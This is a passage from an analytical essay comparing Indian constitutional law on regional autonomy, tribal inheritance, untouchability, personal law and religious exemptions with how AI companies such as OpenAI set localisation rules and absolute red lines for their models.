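
The default matters because governments are often slow to act. A community in a Scheduled Area that dislikes a new law has to persuade the Governor to exclude it, while Nagaland's assembly can keep a law out by doing nothing.

An Act of Parliament on aviation safety would concern none of the four subjects, so it would apply in Nagaland as it does in Delhi. An Act giving every daughter in India an equal share of her father's fields would concern both Naga customary law and the ownership of land, so it would have no effect in Nagaland until the assembly voted to accept it. Many Acts are harder to classify, and if someone sues, a court has to decide whether the Act concerns any of the four subjects.

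Small differences in wording can affect whether a national law applies in a region. In the Constitution of India's *Temporary, Transitional and Special Provisions*, Nagaland's protection covers land "and its resources", but Mizoram's covers only land, so Nagaland has a stronger argument for keeping out a national mining law.

Article 371A also protected a minority region inside Nagaland. For at least the state's first ten years, Acts of the Nagaland assembly did not apply in Tuensang district unless the Governor extended them on the advice of the district's regional council. This gave the people of Tuensang a safeguard against other Nagas similar to the one Nagas had against Parliament.

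### Women's seats in Nagaland's towns

Article 243T of the constitution, which Parliament added through the 74th Amendment, reserves at least a third of elected municipal seats for women. According to Hindustan Times (2024), tribal organisations in Nagaland argued that the reservation violated Article 371A and that women had never been part of such bodies in the state.

The first objection is legally difficult. Article 371A blocks an "Act of Parliament", but Article 243T is part of the constitution itself, which suggests that Article 243T applies. However, Article 371A also begins "Notwithstanding anything in this Constitution", and the objectors could argue that those words put Naga custom above Article 243T. The second objection is weaker because the absence of women from past councils does not prove that custom forbids them to serve, and elected town councils are a modern institution created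 by statute.

Nagaland held its first municipal elections in 2004, without reserving seats for women. Women's rights activists then sued for the reservation, in a case that Outlook India's *Nagaland elects 102 women in historic civic body polls* says Rosemary Dzüvichu led. A single judge issued directions in October 2011, but Eastern Mirror reported that a two-judge bench replaced them the following July. In September 2012 the state assembly resolved to exempt Nagaland from Article 243T. Article 371A gives the assembly no express power to reject another part of the constitution. The activists challenged the resolution in their appeal to the Supreme Court.

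Nagaland tried to hold municipal elections with seats reserved for women in early 2017, and the dispute turned violent. Police gunfire killed two men in the city of Dimapur on 1 February. The next day, crowds in the capital, Kohima, burned the municipal council office, the press club and an Intelligence Bureau office, according to Samrat X's *Nagaland Protests* (2017). He attributed the unrest to suspicion, frustration and political manoeuvring as well as to patriarchy. Tribal bodies also opposed a tax on land and property that came with municipal government. The state government declared the election process void, according to Madhyamam's *SC gives one last opportunity to implement 33 woman reservation in Nagaland*.

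Nagaland scheduled another election for May 2023, then cancelled it by repealing its Municipal Act (Vajiram & Ravi, *Why Did The Nagaland Government Repeal Its Municipal Act*). The Supreme Court suspended the cancellation and told the state that it had breached an earlier order (The Wire, *SC Slams Centre for Not Ensuring Implementation of Women’s Reservation in Nagaland*). In April the judges recorded that nothing so far showed that Naga custom denied women an equal part in these elections. The central government's lawyer agreed in July and added that Article 243T "unambiguously applies". In their July order, the judges said they were not touching the state's special status and gave the state "one last of the last opportunities" (Supreme Court of India, *Peoples Union for Civil Liberties (PUCL) versus The State of Nagaland*, 2023).

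On 1 September 2023 the state consulted the heads of 16 major and 7 minor tribes. The state's lawyer told the Supreme Court of India (2023) that all of them had accepted the one-third reservation. The assembly passed a new Municipal Act on 9 November (Mokokchung Times, *Supreme Court upholds constitutional mandate for women's representation in Nagaland*, 2023).

Nagaland finally held its urban local body elections on 26 June 2024. Women won 102 of the 278 seats, or nearly 37 per cent, including eight seats also open to men. Turnout was 81.66 per cent (Morung Express, *NDPP sweeps ULBs polls in Nagaland*, 2024). The state had elected the first two women to its assembly only the year before, sixty years after its formation (Saikia, *Women and Women's Quota in Urban Local Bodies in Nagaland*, 2024).

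Eastern Mirror (2024) reported that 14 of the 39 councils held no election because tribal bodies in the six eastern districts called a boycott. The main tribal organisation there wants a separate territory. These districts were once part of Tuensang, which had its own protection from the state assembly, so the demand for autonomy within Nagaland has continued after that arrangement ended.

In July 2024 the Supreme Court closed the case because the election had made it unnecessary, as Morung Express' *Women Reservation* (2024) reported, so it never gave a final ruling on whether Article 371A can override Article 243T. Its most useful step was to ask for evidence of the custom. This let the judges press for women's seats without claiming a power to overrule Naga custom, and it left room for the tribal heads to agree. But the appeal lasted twelve years, and the state's towns went two decades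 without a municipal election, which left men as well as women without elected councils.

### Daughters, land and proof of custom

Inheritance customs among Scheduled Tribes vary by tribe and region, and local land statutes sometimes turn a custom into written law. The Hindu Succession Act excludes these tribes across India unless the central government decides otherwise, and recent state civil codes also exclude them.

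The Chota Nagpur Tenancy Act of 1908, which covers a plateau in eastern India, passes certain tribal landholdings down the male line. Madhu Kishwar, who edited the women's magazine *Manushi*, challenged it in the Supreme Court with three tribal women, including a widow and a married daughter of the Ho tribe. The court twice asked the state of Bihar to consider changing the law. A state board of ministers and legislators from tribal areas refused. It argued that women already had the use of family land, and that more tribal land would pass to outsiders if daughters inherited.

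Justice K. Ramaswamy answered this argument in his separate opinion in *Madhu Kishwar & Ors. Etc. vs. State of Bihar & Ors* (1996). He pointed out that sons could already divide the land and that state law restricted sales to people outside the tribes. He would have read "male descendants" to include women, who would have had to offer the land to male relatives before selling it to anyone else.

The other two judges disagreed. In their majority opinion in the Supreme Court of India's *Madhu Kishwar & Ors vs State Of Bihar & Ors* (1996), they warned that striking down the male-line rule as unequal would bring "chaos" to the existing law. They relied instead on the right to livelihood, which the court treats as part of the right to life. A man's female dependants could stay on the land for as long as they needed it to earn a living, and male heirs could take it only after that. This protected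 women from destitution but did not make them equal heirs, since a daughter with another source of income could still lose the land to a male relative. Kishwar (2022) recounts that two of the women in the case died before the judgment.

In July 2025 the court went further in a case where nobody could prove the custom. Dhaiya, a woman of the Gond tribe, had five brothers, and her heirs sought her share of her father's property. Three lower courts rejected the claim because the heirs had not proved a Gond custom that let daughters inherit. In *Ram Charan & Ors. versus Sukhram & Ors* (2025), two judges of the Supreme Court of India held that the lower courts had started from the wrong assumption. Those courts could as easily have presumed that daughters inherit and asked the other side to prove the opposite. Because neither side had proved a custom, the judges relied on an 1875 statute that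 told courts to fill gaps by "justice, equity and good conscience", together with the constitutional right to equality, and gave Dhaiya's heirs an equal share.

Three months later, in *Nawang vs Bahadur* (2025), the Supreme Court struck out a High Court of Himachal Pradesh order that daughters in the state's tribal areas should inherit under the Hindu Succession Act instead of by custom. It did so because the Act excludes Scheduled Tribes and the question had not properly come up in the case. Judges may therefore rely on equality to fill a gap in custom, but they may not apply another community's statute to a whole region. ThePrint reported that the court has repeatedly asked Parliament to change the law.

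It is less certain whether a daughter can inherit if her tribe can prove a custom of male-only inheritance. The July judgment's broad language on equality would help her, including its remark that customs "cannot remain stuck in time". But two judges wrote it, and they could not overrule the three who decided Madhu Kishwar's case.

An AI system can make the same mistake as the lower courts in Dhaiya's case. The Supreme Court thought their presumption against daughters came from Hindu law, which did not apply to the family. A model has probably been trained on far more text about Hindu law than about Gond custom, and it may use Hindu law to fill gaps in what it knows about the custom. If Dhaiya's son asked about his mother's share, a careful system would tell him that Gond custom varies, ask what evidence his family has, and explain what a court may do if they have none.

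### Country versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI accepts that a country may need its own version of a model. In May 2025, it announced OpenAI for Countries, a programme coordinated with the US government that offers other governments data centres and a ChatGPT customised for their citizens (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), published on 6 February, explains what such a version may change. A pilot for students in Estonia, for example, uses the local curriculum and teaching methods.

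In OpenAI's consumer products, such as ChatGPT, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If a law requires OpenAI to leave something out, the model must tell the user in each response what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it. The model must also identify added material. Separate "red-line principles", which rule out uses such as persecution and mass surveillance, apply to every deployment, including government ones.

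These commitments can conflict. Removing facts that a law forbids can skew an answer even if everything left in it is true. Suppose a country bans criticism of its courts, and a student asks whether its judges are independent. If a model gives the official view with a notice that something has been left out, the student knows about the omission but still sees only facts that favour the government.

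On the day OpenAI published the policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an AI conglomerate in Abu Dhabi, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). OpenAI officials said it was for the government's own use. It would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. A person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. The parties were still settling the details.

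OpenAI would make the changes by further training an existing model, which costs much less than building a new one. It also planned to keep offering the global ChatGPT in the UAE, with notices where Emirati law forbids certain content. As Albergotti points out, a model's output is hard to predict and users may find ways around its restrictions, so a government may not get all the control it wants.

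The strongest parts of OpenAI's policy may not apply to the government version. Its promises about balance and notices cover products that OpenAI offers to consumers, which may not include a chatbot that a ministry or G42 runs for officials. The Model Spec also lets developers tell a model to take a side, so a government acting as a developer could have more freedom to dictate the model's political positions than OpenAI allows itself in ChatGPT.

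### Who speaks for the residents

Elected bodies hold much of the power over regional rules in India, although they did not always negotiate those rules. Nagaland came out of the 16-Point Agreement of 1960, which a text on the government's Press Information Bureau site calls "a solemn political Agreement". A convention of tribal leaders, rather than an elected legislature, negotiated it for the Nagas. Mizoram's protection followed a 1986 peace accord with an armed movement. In each of these two states, an elected assembly now decides whether to accept an Act of Parliament, and residents can vote its members out or challenge its decisions in court.

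Residents of the UAE have much less influence over the rules of a chatbot. The country's Federal National Council is only advisory, and voters choose just half its members. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the president's brother and the national security adviser. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. The government is a customer with ties to an investor, so OpenAI has commercial reasons to accommodate it. No outside judge decides whether a requested change goes too far.

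Elections would not solve the whole problem. Nagaland's elected assembly voted to exempt the state from reserving seats for women, and elected legislators from tribal areas opposed equal inheritance in Bihar. In both disputes, women also needed a court where they could challenge their own representatives' position. An AI company that negotiates only with a government, even a democratic one, may miss the same kind of disagreement.

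The Supreme Court's demand for evidence would be a useful rule for such negotiations. When a government says its culture requires a restriction, an AI company could ask for proof and consult people outside the government, including those the restriction would affect. OpenAI's policy on notices refers to "legal requirements", which is a stricter test than a claim about culture, although a government that controls the legislature can meet it by passing a law.

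### The limits of disclosure

A notice shows users that a censored answer is incomplete, so they can look elsewhere. Journalists can also ask a model many questions and record which ones produce notices.

Notices work best for deletions. A political slant often depends on which facts come first and how much space critics get, so a model trained to favour one side may have no specific omission to report. Researchers could look for such a slant by putting the same questions to the local and global versions and comparing the answers, but they would need access to both, which may be difficult if the local version is only for officials. The model may also fail to give a required notice, because it sometimes doesn't follow its instructions.

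A notice that information has been removed does not give the user that information or a way to challenge its removal. In the UAE, switching to the global ChatGPT would not give users access to content that Emirati law forbids, because OpenAI plans to restrict that version too.

Giving the reason for a regional rule may matter more than giving notice of it. Bihar had to explain to the Supreme Court why daughters should not inherit, and once its fear of losing tribal land was on record, Justice Ramaswamy could point to laws that already restricted sales of that land. A message that cites only a statute gives readers much less to dispute. An AI company could publish each government's request, the reason the government gave and the evidence the company accepted, so that residents and outside experts could dispute them.

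## Setting rights that no community rule may override

The Supreme Court weighed Bihar's reasons for keeping tribal land in the male line. India's constitution rules out that kind of defence for a few practices. A village cannot justify untouchability on the grounds that the custom is old, sincere or popular. The state can limit most other rights for good reasons, and a separate doctrine restricts how Parliament can amend the constitution. Uncodified personal law, a large body of community rules, has largely escaped review under the fundamental rights since 1951.

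### A ban without exceptions

In March 1927 B. R. Ambedkar, a lawyer from a caste treated as untouchable, led a crowd of fellow Dalits to drink from a public tank in Mahad, in western India. The municipality had already opened the tank to everyone, but upper-caste residents still kept Dalits away. Ambedkar later chaired the committee that drafted India's constitution. A right against the government alone would not have helped the Dalits at Mahad, because their neighbours were the ones excluding them.

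Article 17 therefore binds private persons as well as the state, as the Supreme Court confirmed in a 1982 case about construction workers for the Asian Games. It has no exception for public order, morality or religious belief. Parliament set the punishments in 1955, in what is now called the Protection of Civil Rights Act. Anyone who keeps a person from a public well on the ground of untouchability faces one to six months in prison and a small fine. The Act also punishes people who encourage untouchability in writing, including those who justify it on religious grounds. If the victim belongs to a Scheduled Caste, the constitution's term for the listed Dalit castes, the court presumes that untouchability was the motive unless the accused proves otherwise. A later statute on caste atrocities allows up to five years in prison for blocking access to water. In 1992 the Supreme Court restored convictions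 of men in Karnataka who had kept Dalits from a new borewell.

The constitution bans untouchability but does not define it, so courts have to decide what the ban covers. In 1958 the Mysore High Court limited the term to the historical caste practice, whereas one judge in the Sabarimala case thought it also covered the exclusion of menstruating women. When a rule has no exceptions, people who want a different result argue about what its terms mean instead.

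The ban has also not ended untouchability. In the India Human Development Survey of 2011–12, about 27 per cent of households admitted practising it in some form.

### Rights that allow limits

The state can justify restricting most fundamental rights. Article 19 guarantees freedoms such as speech and association but allows "reasonable restrictions" for listed purposes. In recent decisions the Supreme Court has often tested restrictions for proportionality. It asks whether the restriction has a legitimate aim, whether it serves that aim, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the benefit justifies the harm to the right.

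An early bigamy case shows how much can depend on who weighs religious practice against social reform. In 1946 the province of Bombay made bigamy a crime for Hindus, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Several of the accused argued that the Act violated their religious freedom, because a Hindu man needed a son for his spiritual welfare and might have to marry again to get one. Chief Justice M. C. Chagla of the Bombay High Court rejected the argument in *The State Of Bombay vs Narasu Appa Mali* (1951). He distinguished religious belief, which the state protects, from religious practice, which must give way to public order, health or social welfare. He added that a man without a son could adopt one. Even if polygamy were part of Hinduism, Article 25 allows laws for social reform, and he left the elected legislature to decide what counts as reform.

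The accused also complained of unequal treatment, since Muslim men could still marry more than one wife. Chagla replied that equality permits distinctions with a reasonable basis. Hindus traditionally regarded marriage as a sacrament and Muslims regarded it as a contract, and the state could introduce reform one community at a time. He accepted even the Act's harsher procedure, which let police arrest a Hindu bigamist without a complaint from his wife and barred her from settling the case. He thought most Hindu wives would otherwise protect their husbands.

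The claimants' rights gave them little protection here because Chagla asked whether the legislature had a reason for the law, not whether a milder law would have worked. A modern court might uphold the same ban on polygamy but question the special procedure more closely. When a right allows limits, its strength therefore depends on the test a court applies to those limits.

### A core that Parliament cannot amend

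A legislature with enough votes can rewrite a constitution. In 1967, India's Supreme Court held that Parliament could not take away any fundamental right, and Parliament responded by amending the constitution to give itself that power. In *Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala* (1973), the head of a Hindu monastery challenged land reform laws and the constitutional amendments that protected them.

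Thirteen judges of India's Supreme Court, the largest panel in its history, heard Kesavananda Bharati v. State of Kerala (1973). They allowed Parliament to amend every part of the constitution, including the fundamental rights, but held by seven votes to six that it could not destroy the constitution's basic structure. No article lists what belongs to this structure. Chief Justice S. M. Sikri named the supremacy of the constitution, democratic and republican government, secularism, the separation of powers and federalism. Other judges gave different lists, and later panels have added to them.

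The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in *Minerva Mills v. Union of India* (1980). During the Emergency of 1975–77, when Indira Gandhi's government jailed opponents and censored the press, Parliament passed the 42nd Amendment. One clause barred courts from reviewing any constitutional amendment and declared Parliament's amending power unlimited. The five judges unanimously struck down that clause, reasoning that a body with limited power cannot use it to give itself unlimited power.

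The judges also struck down, by four votes to one, a clause that barred challenges under Articles 14 and 19 to any law carrying out a Directive Principle. This mattered for family law because a uniform civil code is one of the Directive Principles. Under the clause, Parliament could have enacted a code that treated women unequally, and women could not have challenged it under Article 14.

The basic structure doctrine limits Parliament's power to amend the constitution. It does not keep every fundamental right unchanged. For example, Parliament removed the right to property from Part III in 1978. Courts do not normally use the doctrine to test a temple's rules or a family custom, so it is a different kind of protection from the ban on untouchability.

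### The gap for personal law

The accused in the Bombay bigamy cases also argued that Muslim polygamy had become void in 1950 because it let men, but not women, have several spouses. If so, there was no reason for the Act to treat Muslims differently. Article 13(1) voids all "laws in force" that conflict with fundamental rights, so the court had to decide whether those words included personal law, and its decision still affects millions of families.

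Chagla admitted that the argument was attractive. The article's definition of "laws in force" only gives examples, and he saw no reason why rights should matter less in personal law than in statutes. He rejected it anyway, mainly for these reasons:

- Article 13 mentions "custom or usage" but not personal law. A colonial statute of 1915 had named personal law and custom separately, so he thought the framers had left out personal law on purpose. In his view custom was a departure from personal law, not a part of it.
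- If Article 13 had already struck down unequal personal law, the framers would not have needed Article 17 or the clause in Article 25 about opening Hindu temples to all castes.
- Article 44 and the legislatures' power over marriage and succession both assume that separate personal laws will continue until a legislature changes them.

Justice P. B. Gajendragadkar, who sat with Chagla, reached the same result by a narrower reading. He thought "laws in force" meant laws made by a legislature or similar authority, whereas Hindu and Muslim law came from scripture. He thought even custom fell outside Article 13(1). Both judges added that the rules allowing polygamy would be valid even if Article 13(1) applied, because they did not discriminate "only" on the ground of sex. The judges cited religious, social and economic reasons for polygamy, including the Hindu wish for a son.

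The argument from Article 17 is weak. That article binds private persons and creates a crime, and Article 13 does neither, so Article 17 would have been useful even if Article 13 covered personal law. The appeal to scripture also leaves out the state's role. British judges decided which texts to apply and how to read them, and a court order makes a daughter's smaller share binding on her. Article 13's silence about personal law and the wording of Article 44 better support the judges' view, though Article 44 could also mean that the framers wanted one code and expected courts to remove the worst inequalities in the meantime. Chagla himself wrote that the question was not free from difficulty.

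Justice D. Y. Chandrachud criticised the Narasu Appa Mali ruling in the 2018 Sabarimala case. He wrote that protecting custom and personal law from review would deny the primacy of the constitution, according to LiveLaw's *The 1951 Bombay HC Judgments That Unleashed A Genie And A Ghost*. He wrote only for himself on this point, and the ruling remains influential eight years later. A High Court decision does not bind the Supreme Court, but the Supreme Court affirmed this one in 1997 and quoted it with approval in 2003, according to the legal blog Law and Other Things. In the triple talaq case, two judges avoided the issue by reviewing a statute, the 1937 Shariat Act.

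Whether a woman can challenge an unequal inheritance rule depends on how the rule became law. Until 1991, a Parsi daughter who received half her brother's share could have challenged the section of the Indian Succession Act that set it. A Muslim daughter who receives the same half share has no such section to challenge, because the fractions come from uncodified law. A woman excluded from inheriting by tribal custom might have a stronger case, at least on Chagla's reading, because he thought Article 13 covered custom.

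Two current challenges to Muslim inheritance law deal with this problem differently. One challenges section 2 of the 1937 Act under the rights to equality and liberty, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Challenge to Muslim Personal Law (Shariat) Application Act, 1937* (2026). Article 13 plainly covers section 2 because it is part of a statute. In the other, Imtiazhussain Shahabuddin Mulla challenges the uncodified rules themselves, which confronts the 1951 ruling directly. The New Indian Express' *SC seeks Centre's response to PIL challenging unequal inheritance rights* (2026) reported that the court had asked the government to reply. Polygamy is also before the court again. Mehta (2026), in *Supreme Court Seeks Centre's Response On Plea Challenging Muslim Polygamy Practice*, described a petition to apply the bigamy law to everyone.

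The judges have seemed reluctant to act alone. At a hearing in March 2026 they called the challenge to Muslim inheritance law a "very good case" but thought it better for the legislature to decide, according to Rediff's *Time has come for Uniform Civil Code, but best left to legislature* (2026). Chief Justice Surya Kant worried that striking down the 1937 Act would create a void and leave Muslim women with less than they have now. His concern has a historical basis, because the Act replaced local customs that often gave daughters nothing. Prashant Bhushan, the petitioners' lawyer, answered that the Indian Succession Act would fill the gap. Justice Joymalya Bagchi cited the 1951 ruling and asked whether uncodified Muslim law would not continue without the Act, The Wire reported. He also doubted that a court could declare all bigamous marriages unconstitutional, according to Deccan Chronicle.

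### Constitutional morality

Some judges have used the phrase "constitutional morality" to extend the protection of minorities and individuals. Ambedkar used it more narrowly in November 1948, to explain to the Constituent Assembly why the draft constitution contained so much administrative detail. He borrowed the term from George Grote, a historian of ancient Greece, who meant by it a respect for constitutional forms that both officials and their critics share. Ambedkar called it "not a natural sentiment" and said that Indians had yet to learn it. Until they did, he thought it safer to write the details of administration into the constitution than to trust legislatures with them.

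Section 377 of India's colonial Penal Code punished sex "against the order of nature" with up to life imprisonment. In 2013 two judges upheld it, partly because gay and transgender people were a very small part of the population. In *Navtej Singh Johar v. Union of India* (2018), five judges unanimously overruled that decision and stopped the section from applying to private, consensual sex between adults. They held that constitutional morality must prevail over social morality, so a minority's rights did not depend on its size or popularity.

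The rights to equality, liberty and expression could have supported that decision without the phrase. The phrase may matter much more to the nine judges in the Sabarimala review. If "morality" in Article 26 means constitutional morality, the right to equality limits a denomination's rights, and the words missing from that article make little difference. The Supreme Court Observer lists the meaning of "morality" among the questions before the judges.

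Solicitor General Tushar Mehta, who represents the central government, asked the judges in April 2026 to abandon the doctrine. Verdictum (2026) reported that he called it vague, elastic and subjective. Another lawyer, Kaul, argued that Indian debates had used the term only about governance and never as a limit on religious freedom. He warned that the doctrine would bring every fundamental right and the preamble into Article 26, but Justice Amanullah replied that this need not follow, according to LiveLaw's live updates from the court.

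Lawyers on the other side relied on the constitution's record of reforming religion. Sanjay Hegde cited the Vaikom Satyagraha, a 1920s protest by people whom upper castes kept off the roads around a temple. Shadan Farasat questioned whether prevailing social attitudes could define morality, according to the Supreme Court Observer. Under that definition, a majority that approved of an exclusion would also decide whether it was moral.

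Mehta's objection is strong where judges use "constitutional morality" to add a limit that the framers left out of Article 26. A judge who relies on the doctrine should at least name the right involved and explain why it binds the denomination. Otherwise neither believers nor their critics can predict which practices will survive. But the word "morality" is in Article 26, and somebody has to interpret it. If judges dropped the doctrine, they would have to choose another standard, which might be just as subjective.

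### OpenAI's red lines

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec opens with "red-line principles", a list of commitments about how anyone may use its models. Some apply to every deployment, and others apply only to OpenAI's own consumer products, such as ChatGPT. OpenAI encourages developers to follow the second group but does not require them to.

| Commitment | Where it applies | How much it leaves to judgment |
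|---|---|---|
| No help with severe harms, such as weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, child abuse, persecution or mass surveillance | Everywhere | Little for weapons or child abuse, more for persecution |
| No use for targeted or large-scale exclusion, manipulation, or weakening people's autonomy or civic participation | Everywhere | A lot, because "exclusion" and "manipulation" need definitions |
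| Protection of privacy | Everywhere | A lot, because privacy depends on context |
| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | OpenAI's consumer products | Some |
| Openness about important rules and the reasons for them | OpenAI's consumer products | Some |
| Customisation and localisation do not override any principle above the lowest level | OpenAI's consumer products | Little, apart from an exception for legal compliance |

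Few of these root rules are absolute in the way Article 17 is. The closest match is a more detailed rule in the Spec against sexual content involving minors. This is the only type of content that OpenAI classes as "prohibited", meaning that a model must not produce it even when translating or summarising a user's own text. Other root rules require judgment. For example, a model may quote hateful propaganda to explain why it is harmful, and may give out a mayor's office number but not her personal one. These rules resemble the rights that allow limits, except that the model does the weighing.

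The consumer commitments are more like Article 14, which binds the state but not most private bodies. They do not require a Parsi trust that builds its own assistant on OpenAI's model to explain its rules to mourners.

Nothing in the Spec works like India's basic structure doctrine. OpenAI can rewrite a red line, and no outside body can strike down the change as the Supreme Court struck down parts of the 42nd Amendment. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain change because any change has to be explicit. That helps critics notice a revision but doesn't let them stop it. OpenAI could come closer to the Indian system by giving an independent body a veto over changes to a few red lines, though it would first have to list those lines more clearly than the judges listed the features of the basic structure in 1973.

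The red lines also have a gap like the one for personal law. The ban on overriding the Spec through localisation has an exception for "legal compliance", so a government can escape the ban by passing a law, though the commitments that apply everywhere would still hold. OpenAI's February 2026 summary leaves this exception out of its sentence on customisation and mentions legal requirements only in its promise to tell users about omissions, so readers could easily think the protection is broader than it is.

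Another gap could come from patterns a model learns from its training data, which nobody wrote down as rules. Suppose a model was trained on thousands of descriptions of villages where Dalits live apart, and it assigns them a separate water point when asked to plan a village. No developer or user asked for this, so a floor that only forbids certain instructions would miss it. An AI company should instead define the floor by what the model produces or does, whatever the cause. Testers could then look for caste separation in plans where nobody had asked for it.

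### A notice about a village well

Suppose the secretary of a village committee asks an AI assistant for a notice saying that Dalits may not draw water from the village well. Under Indian law, posting the notice would be an offence because it encourages untouchability, and enforcing it would be a separate offence, whatever the village's traditions.

Several rules in the Spec support the same answer. The red line against targeted exclusion applies to every deployment. One root rule forbids help with illegal conduct, and another forbids hateful content against protected groups. In an example under the second rule, a user asks for a Brooklyn roommate advertisement that says "No white people", and the model should write it without the racial condition. In a companion example, the model should agree to write "No parents".

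Caste is missing from the Spec's list of protected groups, which names race, religion, gender, sexual orientation and disability and ends with "etc." A model would probably treat Dalits as a protected group, but a company that serves India has little reason to leave the model to infer this. Naming caste would also help when the user is in a country whose law does not mention caste.

The Spec also lets a model translate or correct text that the user supplies, even if it would refuse to write that text itself. A Dalit resident who wants the notice in English for a police complaint should get a translation. If the secretary pastes in his own draft and asks for better grammar, the model should still refuse, because the exception does not cancel the rule against illegal conduct, which also covers improvements to a user's plan.

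Careful wording could hide the exclusion. "Only residents of the upper street may use this well" sounds neutral, but it could have the same effect in a village where castes live on separate streets. An assistant cannot know the layout of every village, but it could ask why the other residents need a different source and offer a notice that rations water by the hour or by household size. That would address a real shortage without excluding anyone by caste.

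### Rules for a prayer group

Suppose a woman asks a model to write the rules for a women-only prayer group that meets weekly in her home. Like the roommate example, this excludes people because of a characteristic on the Spec's list. A model that copied that example mechanically might refuse her or rewrite the rules to admit men.

The assistant should write the rules for a woman who wants to host a women's prayer group at home, and should do the same for a man who wants a men's group. Refusing would misread both the Spec and the Indian distinction. The Spec's rule concerns content that demeans or dehumanises a group, and a women's prayer group need not do either. Article 15(1) forbids the state from discriminating by sex but does not bind a private host. Article 15(2) does reach private conduct, but it covers places such as shops, hotels and public wells, not a prayer meeting at home. The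 woman's own freedoms of religion and association also support her request.

The answer could change if a men's prayer group also decided how to spend a temple's money, because women would lose a say in a shared institution. The assistant could still draft the rules for prayer but suggest that the group make financial decisions at a meeting open to both sexes. If the group controlled the only place where a woman could mourn her father, her claim would be much stronger, as Goolrokh Gupta's was. The answer depends on what the excluded person loses and whether she can get it elsewhere. The village secretary's rule, however, would be unacceptable even if there were another well next to the first.

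### How long the floor should be

If Article 17 and the criminal law were India's only limits on community rules, a Muslim daughter would have no constitutional claim to an equal inheritance, and Gupta would have none to enter the fire temple. If every private group had to treat the sexes equally, both women would win. But so would a man who wanted to join the women's prayer group, and no religion could reserve its priesthood for men. Communities could keep only those rules that made no distinction the state disliked, which would leave little pluralism.

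The choice between a flat ban and case-by-case judgment depends partly on how often a type of request is harmful and how well the decision-maker can tell. Suppose 1,000 people ask an assistant for rules that exclude one sex, and 50 of these requests would cause serious harm. A flat refusal stops all 50 but turns away 950 harmless requests. An assistant that judges each request and is right nine times in ten lets 5 harmful ones through and turns away 95 harmless ones. Now suppose 1,000 people ask for notices barring a caste from water, and 999 of them intend to use the notices. The same assistant would let about 100 harmful requests through, while a flat refusal would turn away only one harmless user, such as a screenwriter who didn't say the notice was for a film.

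This supports a short list of absolute bans, including one on caste exclusion, and a longer list of rights that the model weighs. It also suggests keeping contested questions about sex and religion on the second list, even when the company has a firm opinion about them. However, a model will make more mistakes in weighing rights than this arithmetic implies. Users can leave out facts, and a model that misjudges one kind of request may repeat the mistake in thousands of conversations before anyone notices, while a trial judge's mistake usually affects one case that a higher court can correct.

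## Deciding when a religious practice earns an exemption

Most rules can allow exemptions, and believers often ask for them. If a state grants every request, its common rules soon bind only people who don't object to them, but if it grants none, religious freedom mostly benefits the majority, whose customs the common rules usually fit already. Since the 1950s, Indian judges have decided many of these requests with the essential religious practices test, which protects a practice only if it is essential to the religion. By 2026, lawyers on both sides of the Sabarimala case were urging the Supreme Court to abandon the test.

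### How judges came to decide what is essential

The test grew out of a dispute over a Madras statute of 1951, which let an official draw up a scheme for running any religious institution that he believed was mismanaging its funds. The head of the Shirur Mutt, a Hindu monastery, objected, and in 1954 seven judges of the Supreme Court had to separate the monastery's religious affairs from its secular ones. They held that what counts as religious should be decided mainly by the religion's own doctrines. If a sect's doctrines call for offering food to an idol at certain hours, the offering is religious even though it costs money and employs servants. The judges also held that a denomination could decide for itself which ceremonies it needed.

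Justice D. Y. Chandrachud's opinion in the Supreme Court of India's Sabarimala judgment (2018) traces how judges' use of the word "essential" changed. They first used it to separate religious matters from secular ones, but then began to confuse "essentially religious" with "essential to religion". Lighting a lamp before an idol is plainly a religious act, but Hinduism would survive without it, so a judge who asks whether it is essential to Hinduism might leave it unprotected.

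Chandrachud placed the change in the late 1950s. In the Devaru case of 1957, a community of Brahmins wanted to keep Dalits out of its temple. The judges studied ancient texts and agreed that temple entry is a matter of religion. But Article 25 lets the state open public Hindu temples to all classes of Hindus, and the judges held that this power prevailed. They still let the Brahmins keep some ceremonies to themselves, because the public's right of worship remained "something substantial and not merely the husk of it".

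A year later, Muslim butchers argued that a ban on killing cattle stopped them from sacrificing cows at the festival of Bakr-Id. The judges read that a Muslim may sacrifice a goat for one person, or a cow or camel for seven. They concluded that because believers had a choice, sacrificing a cow was not obligatory and the constitution did not protect it. The butchers pointed out that a family of seven might afford one cow but not seven goats. The judges called this an economic compulsion, not a religious one. That reasoning removes protection from almost any practice with an approved alternative, even if the poor cannot afford the alternative.

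In the Durgah Committee case of 1961, hereditary attendants at a Sufi shrine in Ajmer challenged a statute that put a committee in charge of its property. They lost mainly because they had never held the rights they claimed. Justice Gajendragadkar also warned that some practices come from superstition and are "unessential accretions" to a religion. He did not need this remark to decide the case, but later judges relied on it to tell believers that practices they considered religious were not part of their religion.

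The test could also protect a practice that did serious harm. The province of Bombay outlawed excommunication in 1949, and the head of the Dawoodi Bohras, a Shia Muslim community, argued that he could not preserve the faith without the power to expel people from it. In the Saifuddin case of 1962, four of five judges agreed and struck down the law. Chief Justice B. P. Sinha dissented, because an expelled Bohra became an outcast who lost the use of the community's mosques and burial grounds. The majority had judged the power by its importance to the religion, which left out the harm to the person expelled.

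The community's lawyers defended that ruling before the nine judges in May 2026. Mukul Rohatgi said there had been no excommunication in 75 years, according to the Supreme Court Observer, while N. K. Kaul had said a day earlier that there had been none in nearly 60. If either is right, the Bohras have kept their faith for decades without using a power that the court protected as necessary to it. The lawyers could answer that the threat of expulsion is enough to maintain discipline.

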